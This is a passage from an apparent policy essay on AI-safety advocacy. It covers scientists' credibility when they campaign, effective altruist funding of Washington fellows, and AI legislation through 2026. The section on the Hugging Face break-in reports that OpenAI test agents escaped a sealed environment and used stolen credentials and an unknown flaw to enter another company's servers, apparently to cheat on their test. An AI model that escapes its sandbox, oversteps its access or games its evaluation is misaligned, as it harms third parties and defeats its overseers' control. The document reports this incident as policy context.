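A second sample of 2,000 people gave similar results. Respondents mostly trusted scientists from the other side less, and Democrats trusted a Democratic scientist about as much as a neutral one. Among 135 journalists, the penalty for Republican scientists was 33 per cent, while the penalty for Democrats was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers thought this was probably because so many of the journalists were liberal.

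These results are compatible with Kotcher's because the two studies tested different kinds of posts. Kotcher's readers thought all of Wilson's posts were more scientific than political, whereas Alabrese and colleagues chose posts that signalled a party affiliation. But the line between scientific and partisan posts isn't sharp. In a further test with fictional economists, just sharing research on a politically charged subject lowered their credibility with some readers. A researcher who asks Congress for safety tests is probably closer to Dr Wilson, and one who appears in an advertisement for a Democratic candidate is closer to the partisan profiles. AI researchers who join the 2026 election campaigns are taking a larger risk than those who ask Congress for the same policies.

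Alabrese and colleagues also asked 128 scientists to predict the penalty, and the scientists overestimated it. Many said they hesitated to post about politics. AE Studio similarly found that effective altruists overestimated how much their peers valued intelligence, and both groups adjust their behaviour to a harsher judgement than they face.

*Science Shouldn't Be Political* (2026), an article in the Journal of Academic Ethics, argues that scientists should generally stay out of politics, except in rare cases where science gains more from their involvement than it loses in public trust. This test makes little sense for a researcher who thinks AI might kill everyone, because it leaves out the lives a law could save. Such a researcher would accept some loss of trust in science to save those lives.

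### The Sagan effect

Scientists may judge one another more harshly than the public judges them. The astronomer Carl Sagan became famous through popular books and television, and the belief that scientists popular with the public do less or worse research is now named after him. According to his biographer Michael Shermer, this belief was why Harvard refused Sagan tenure and the National Academy of Sciences rejected his nomination. Shermer also found that Sagan published an average of one peer-reviewed paper a month from 1957 until his death in 1996.

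So the belief was wrong about Sagan's research, but it still hurt his career. A study of whether popularisers are good scientists therefore can't settle whether other scientists punish them. *Scientists who engage with society perform better academically* (Jensen, Rouquier and colleagues, 2008) examines both questions using records from the CNRS, France's national research organisation. Its roughly 11,000 scientists report their public talks, interviews and similar work every year. The paper uses the reports for 2004 to 2006 and has reliable publication records for 3,659 scientists.

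Scientists who did some outreach published an average of 2.38 papers a year, compared with 2.28 for all scientists studied. The difference is small but very unlikely to be due to chance, and it is the opposite of what the Sagan effect predicts. The quarter of scientists with the weakest citation records were no more likely than the others to do outreach.

To test whether scientists are punished for outreach, the researchers looked at 586 who had applied for promotion to a senior post, 179 of them successfully. Among applicants of similar age and publication record, outreach raised the odds of promotion by about half, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect. The benefit was clear only in the life sciences, and there was no good evidence of a penalty in any field.

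These results don't show that scientists can take up advocacy without harming their careers, because successful people have more opportunities to speak. CNRS scientists who gave press interviews had much better citation records than those who didn't. There was no such gap for helping at open days, as we would expect if journalists call the best-known scientists. About 58 per cent of the most senior scientists did outreach, compared with 44 per cent of the most junior. Among scientists of the same rank, those with better citation records were no more likely to do outreach.

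Outreach could reduce the output of every scientist who does it and still look beneficial, if stronger scientists do it more often. Suppose, as a made-up example, that outreach reduces a scientist's papers by a tenth. Of 100 strong scientists, who would otherwise publish 3 papers a year, 60 do outreach. Of 100 weaker ones, who would otherwise publish 1.5, 30 do. The 90 who do outreach then average 2.25 papers a year, and the 110 who don't average about 2.05.

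The records also omit anyone who left science because colleagues disapproved, and anyone who kept quiet to avoid disapproval. The promotion data partly avoid the first problem by comparing applicants for the same posts, but all those applicants were still at the CNRS. The CNRS's director had also written to its scientists in 2005 asking for outreach to count in evaluations, and their permanent jobs give them much more protection than a young researcher on a one-year contract has.

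Most importantly, the study measured outreach rather than campaigning. It counted a scientist as active after a single talk or interview in three years, and only 4 per cent of CNRS scientists did ten or more. Explaining black holes to schoolchildren also doesn't involve asking a government for anything. The study is good evidence that colleagues are wrong to assume popularisers are failed scientists, but weak evidence about scientists who spend half the week lobbying.

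### What stops scientists from campaigning

Fabian Dablander and colleagues' 2024 survey on climate change covered campaigning more directly. More than 9,000 scientists from all fields replied, and 83 per cent were quite or very worried about climate change, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Scientists and climate change* (2024). About 29 per cent had engaged in advocacy, 23 per cent had joined a legal protest and 10 per cent had taken part in civil disobedience.

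These shares are probably too high for scientists in general. The team sent about 250,000 emails, according to UC San Diego's *Climate Crisis Survey Reveals Scientists’ Willingness to Act*, so fewer than 4 per cent of recipients replied. The researchers acknowledge that people already involved may have been more likely to reply. If none of the non-respondents had ever advocated, the true share would be about 1 per cent. That is surely too low, but it shows how little we can learn from the survey about how common advocacy is.

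The survey is more useful for understanding what holds people back. Dablander's team describes two steps. Scientists first have to become willing to act, and obstacles include doubting that activism works, not identifying with activists, and fearing a loss of credibility or other repercussions. Willing scientists then need time, skills and a group to join.

Both parts of the model fit what people say about AI safety. Elmore thinks people in technology don't identify with protesters, and the former Center for AI Policy staff member complained about the shortage of training. If the model is right, persuading researchers to admire campaigners would do little for those already willing, because they need paid time and someone to teach them.

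Fear of repercussions also has some basis. A German institute fired a climate researcher who wanted to return from fieldwork abroad by slower transport instead of flying, according to Social Science Space's *Survey Suggests University Researchers Feel Powerless to Take Climate Change Action* (2024). He was taking a personal stand, not lobbying for a policy, but a colleague who heard the story might not draw that distinction.

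### From climate scientists to AI researchers

The best-known AI researchers who have spoken out have kept their standing. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to talk freely about the dangers of AI and won the Nobel Prize in physics the next year. Yoshua Bengio signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, and later that year the British government chose him to lead an international scientific report on AI safety. But both had already won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and a doctoral student who signs the same letter has no such reputation. Hinton's and Bengio's careers are therefore weak evidence for the same reason as the CNRS records.

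Daniel Kokotajlo was much less famous when he left OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he believed refusing would cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the condition after journalists reported on it. He went on to lead the AI Futures Project, so speaking out did not end his career, but he could not have known that when he refused.

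His case points to the main reason results on climate may not carry over to AI. Most climate scientists work for universities or public institutes, which a carbon tax would hardly affect. Many AI safety researchers work, or hope to work, for the companies that a law would regulate. Even if the public completely trusted an outspoken AI researcher, a company could still decide not to hire them, and none of the experiments measured that.

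AI researchers also disagree more than climate scientists do. Hinton and Bengio shared their Turing Award with Yann LeCun, who has publicly dismissed their fears. People who hear equally eminent experts contradict one another may conclude that each is only giving an opinion. A climate scientist who calls for lower emissions has the support of nearly the whole field. But AI has divided American voters less than climate change has, so fewer people may be hostile to an AI researcher from the start.

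How much credibility a scientist loses probably also depends on the proposal. Calling for mandatory audits is unlikely to offend many people outside the industry. Calling for a worldwide pause might hurt a researcher's credibility, as calling for compulsory flu shots hurt Dr Wilson's, or it might do no harm, since polls suggest that the public likes the idea. Repeating the experiment with an AI researcher in Dr Wilson's place could test this directly, ideally with congressional staff among the readers, because lobbyists need their trust most.

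Being open about their aims may also help scientists keep the public's trust. Beall and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Anna Rabinovich and others, in which a persuasive message raised trust in climate scientists when readers expected the scientists to persuade them, and lowered it when readers expected the scientists only to inform them. If this applies to AI, a researcher who openly campaigns may lose less trust than one who presents lobbying as neutral advice. That would support Green-Lowe's objection to groups that pass for ordinary think tanks.

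Staying quiet inside an AI company may also hurt a researcher's credibility. According to van Sebille and colleagues, Shahzeen Attari and colleagues found that people trust a climate scientist much less after learning that the scientist has a large carbon footprint. By analogy, the public may discount a warning about extinction from someone who helps to build the technology, as Elmore has argued. A researcher who resigns to campaign would lose access and inside knowledge, but ordinary people might believe them more.

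## Whether attitudes have limited influence on AI policy

A researcher's resignation seems to have influenced the US Senate in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic and said publicly that the two companies cared more about beating their rivals than about safety. Two days later, anonymous sources who knew about the talks told Semafor that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a bipartisan AI safety bill, largely because of Coxon's resignation (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems two months earlier, so Coxon may only have strengthened a worry that senators already had.

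Low regard for advocates could have limited effective altruism's influence on AI policy only if it reduced advocacy and more advocacy would have changed what governments did. The movement's funders gave advocates little money, but the evidence that low regard was the reason is mixed. Whether more money would have changed policy depends on why AI laws have passed or failed.

### Fellows and advisers in Washington

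Effective altruists have spent a good deal on influencing Washington, mostly by funding people who work inside government. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), Fortune's summary of the findings, reports that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had three lieutenants on AI legislation, each with one of these fellows working on AI or a related subject. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a powerful member of a committee that had just unveiled plans to license AI developers, also had one of the fellows, who had come straight from OpenAI. The arrangement was legal because a 1970 law lets non-profits pay such salaries.

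Many of the fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which began with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy. Horizon has placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Horizon says it takes no policy positions and that the host offices decide what fellows work on. Some fellows have published essays criticising the movement's warnings of catastrophe. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, still sees a conflict of interest when fellows work on policies that matter to their funder.

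All this access produced little legislation. Schumer's bipartisan working group published a report in 2024 that recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards. Congress has done little to act on it, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). Fellows can't vote on bills, and they may have improved the report. But the movement had people in the offices that mattered most, so a lack of access can't explain why no law followed.

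The insiders' largest success was probably Biden's executive order of October 2023, which lasted less than fifteen months. Politico reported that staff at RAND, a think tank to which Open Philanthropy gave $16 million that year, had sent the White House "substantial" drafts and had worked especially on the order's reporting requirements for companies. Senator Cruz pointed out in a letter to RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, that the order included all six recommendations a RAND official had made to Congress about six weeks earlier (Senate Commerce Committee 2024). Cruz had a reason to stress the overlap because he wanted to show improper influence, but anyone can check it against the official's testimony.

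Cruz's letter also shows that quiet work can provoke a public backlash. He called the order a plan to control speech and asked RAND to name every employee who had worked on it. He wrongly described Open Philanthropy as the charitable arm of Anthropic and OpenAI, when most of its money came from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune. Moskovitz did own shares in Anthropic, though, which he moved to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. By then they were worth about $500 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. Critics on the right therefore suspect Open Philanthropy of serving AI companies, much as Elmore does, but neither they nor Elmore have shown that the shares affected a grant.

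The attacks have continued. The Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine*, a partisan campaign document, claims Moskovitz has given $135 million to Democrats and nothing to Republicans, and describes the groups his money supports as fronts. Funders who avoided public campaigns partly to protect their reputation have had to defend it anyway.

Insiders have also lost policy fights to companies. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced the chip-sales measure that Congress dropped after Nvidia opposed it. His office did not say whether the fellow had helped with it. Muehlhauser counts export controls on chips among the gains of quiet work. But in December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell one of its more powerful chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy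 Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that by May 2026 officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped.

### How public pressure stopped a ban on state laws

Outside pressure had its clearest success in the summer of 2025. Cruz put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into a large budget bill. Senate rules keep most measures that don't concern the budget out of such bills, so he made federal grants depend on compliance. That gave his opponents an argument governors could easily understand. According to Axios (2025), advocacy groups warned that states with AI laws could lose their share of a $42 billion broadband programme, though only $500 million of the money was for AI.

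Cruz then made a deal with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee who had been their party's loudest critic of the ban. They would shorten it to five years and exempt some laws on child safety and on copying musicians' voices. Advocacy groups objected that a loophole would still leave Tennessee's laws unprotected. Blackburn withdrew from the deal and joined two Democrats in moving to delete the ban. The Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1.

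The people involved explain the result differently. According to PBS, Cruz said the deal could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to it, and blamed "outside interests". The Consumer Federation of America credited a broad coalition whose members had called their senators. Adam Thierer, the policy analyst who first proposed the ban, says in Broadband Breakfast's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* that the deciding factor was Republicans' hostility to large technology companies. These accounts are compatible because the groups gave Blackburn specific reasons to change her mind, and her colleagues were ready to distrust the companies.

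The episode is good evidence that advocacy can decide an AI vote, but weaker evidence that effective altruists would have gained much by funding more of it. The opponents included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy, as well as the conservative Heritage Foundation and children's safety groups. Their main concerns were children, consumers and the rights of states. Some AI safety groups campaigned alongside them, but a coalition that large would probably have won without those groups. The opponents also only had to block a proposal rather than pass one.

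The administration then tried to act without Congress. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws, and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband funding. States responded differently. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026 with a version that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, says lacks many of the original's safety and testing requirements. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law even though the main technology trade group had asked him to veto it.

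### Laws that passed and laws that didn't

The table lists the main outcomes since 2023.

| Date | Measure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Biden's executive order on AI | Trump repealed it in January 2025 |
| September 2024 | California's SB 1047 | The governor vetoed it |
| July 2025 | Ten-year federal ban on state AI laws | The Senate deleted it |
| 2025 | California's SB 53 | Became law |
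| 2025 | New York's RAISE Act | Became law, with effect from January 2027 |
| Early 2026 | Utah's HB 286 | Died in the state senate |
| 2026 | Illinois's SB 315 | Became law |
| September 2026 | White House Accord | Six companies signed a voluntary pledge |
| November 2026 | FRONTIER Act in Congress | Not passed, and under revision |

SB 1047 came closest to being the campaigners' own bill. The Center for AI Safety's action fund co-sponsored it, and Hinton and Bengio supported it. The bill would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophe, and most of the big AI companies opposed it. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, he asked a group of academics to advise him on what to do instead. Their report influenced SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. State senator Scott Wiener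 wrote both bills. The campaign made AI safety a subject that the governor had to deal with, and the experts then helped produce a bill he would sign. Newsom probably would not have asked for their advice without the campaign.

New York's law came from Alex Bores, and Illinois's from the state representative Daniel Didech. Illinois was the first state to require safety audits by third parties, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). The Center for AI Policy had, above all, wanted Congress to require audits, and Illinois did so about a year after the Center closed. This suggests that the idea did not depend on a single group, though a state law is a much weaker achievement than the federal one the Center sought.

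Utah's bill shows how little it can take to stop a state AI bill. It resembled SB 53 and passed a House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote to the state senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill's Republican author, Doug Fiefia, withdrew it, but in June he beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5, and he plans to bring the bill back.

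Congress has passed nothing like these state laws. In 2024, lawmakers and lobbyists attributed this to the industry's lobbying, according to ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*. The lobbyists had reason to exaggerate their influence, but the lawmakers had less. The number of organisations lobbying on AI had almost tripled to 460 in 2023, and a few more advocates would have had trouble matching lobbying on that scale.

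The long campaign for a federal law on children's online safety has supporters in both parties, and almost nobody looks down on its cause, yet the bill has repeatedly stalled. If Congress can't pass a technology law that most people already favour, greater respect for AI campaigners would probably not have been enough to pass an AI law. More money might have improved the odds, but nobody can say by how much.

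### After the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents with reduced safeguards in an environment it thought was sealed off from the internet. The agents found a way out, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to get into the servers of Hugging Face, where developers store and share AI models and code. OpenAI said the agents were looking for information that would help them cheat on the test.

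Politicians responded quickly. On 23 July members of the House introduced a "kill switch" bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September Republican Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation and chaired a hearing on "rogue AI", where he argued that AI developers should be liable for the harm their products do, like any other manufacturer. The day before the hearing, the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI to stop its agents from entering other people's systems without permission (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

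Some of what followed the break-in had other causes. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, on the same day as the kill switch bill, but they had already published a draft AI bill in early June, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). One safety group complained that the draft did too little about advanced AI, and 203 state legislators later signed a letter against its three-year freeze on state laws. The FRONTIER Act would still have barred states from adding their own rules on audits, risk transparency and incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed letting stronger state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The legislators' objections or the election could explain that change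 as well as the break-in does.

The Center for AI Policy had prepared for a moment like this, but it came about a year after the Center closed. Two bills appeared in Congress within days of OpenAI's disclosure, but members didn't agree on which bills to pass, and Hawley's hearing ended without agreement on what to do next. A trusted lobbyist might have helped members agree. Still, by 2026 Public First had far more money than the Center ever did, and its side hadn't passed a federal law either.

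The hearing also gives some support to people who prefer research. One of the main witnesses was Chris Painter, the president of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He asked for more public reporting on incidents and safeguards, and several senators agreed (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). METR had investigated the break-in, so he could tell them what had happened, which few lobbyists could have done.

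The White House preferred a pledge, and on 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called it "morally binding", but Blumenthal said companies could simply decide not to be morally bound any more. The signatories accepted in principle the kind of audit the Center had wanted to make compulsory, but opponents of a law may also use the accord to argue that Congress doesn't need one.

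### Are calls to slow AI still fringe?

In 2023, support for a pause was mostly confined to open letters and small protests. By the autumn of 2026, it had prominent supporters. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban "superintelligent AI" and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has written safety rules. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter on the subject in July. In September, Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among the companies on how fast to go, and cooperation between countries. Altman said he agreed that pacing was needed.

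A slowdown is no longer a fringe idea, but a legal pause remains a minority position in Washington, and most of these people want something much milder than PauseAI US does. Wiener, Bores and Didech asked the companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework, verified by third parties, and said the framework should not replace government action. Amodei also wants the companies to coordinate. Only the Sanders and Casar bill would impose something like a pause by law, and it would bind one country. At Hawley's hearing, senators disagreed about whether slowing down would hand the lead to China, and the White House still prefers voluntary commitments.

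The timing suggests that events influenced politicians more than campaigners did. Elmore and others had been asking for a pause for three years, and polls had been favourable for as long, but most of the prominent endorsements came in the few months around the break-in. The politicians' explanations are consistent with this. Wiener, Bores and Didech called the incident "a warning shot", the sources for the bipartisan Senate bill pointed to Coxon, and none of them mentioned a protest.

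Politicians may not know, or may not want to say, where they got an idea. The break-in was a computer security failure, and Congress could have responded with rules about passwords and server access. Legislators instead discussed rogue AI and superintelligence, which suggests that people had prepared them to see it that way. Researchers, authors, insiders and protesters had all been spreading that interpretation for years, so it is hard to credit any one group. Wiener and Bores had also written safety laws before the break-in, so the event changed their demands more than their beliefs.

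One test of Elmore's view of campaigning would be whether support grew faster where PauseAI US had organised than in similar places where it hadn't. This would be fairly easy to check by congressional district, because representatives' public statements about a pause are on record and the group knows where its volunteers live.

### The votes in the next Congress

Voters had become more worried by November. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds said that AI would do society more harm than good, and more than half said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, NDTV Profit reported. Wiener won a seat in the House, as did Manny Rutinel, who co-wrote Colorado's AI law. Industry money seems to have achieved less than its donors hoped. Super PACs backed by the crypto and AI industries were on the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races called by the following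 morning, according to White's (2026) *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. That count combines two industries, and Democrats did well almost everywhere that year, so it doesn't show that AI decided any of the races.

The public's worry is also broader than the field's. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres, which does not address the risk of systems escaping human control. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters on this issue more than they fear the industry's spending. If he is right, the people who organise those voters will strongly influence what the laws cover, and the movement's funders have funded very little of that organising. Low support for grassroots work could do the most harm here, whether it comes from disrespect or caution.

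Insiders have also made small gains. In November, Democrats and Republicans in the House started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to draft bills and advise Congress when AI systems malfunction. It has more than two dozen members. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, has not ruled out a select committee on AI, one of the few policies that AI Futures Project fully supports. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdiction, and greater respect for advocates would not change that.

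Extra advocacy could matter for winning Republican votes. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so they need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, which means 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House. Some Republicans, such as Hawley and Blackburn, already distrust AI companies. But Good Ventures has declined to fund some right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, so a shortage of Republican votes could partly result from a donor's politics. Trahan is considering going ahead without Obernolte, who has not accepted her changes to the FRONTIER Act, and that would make Republican votes harder to find.
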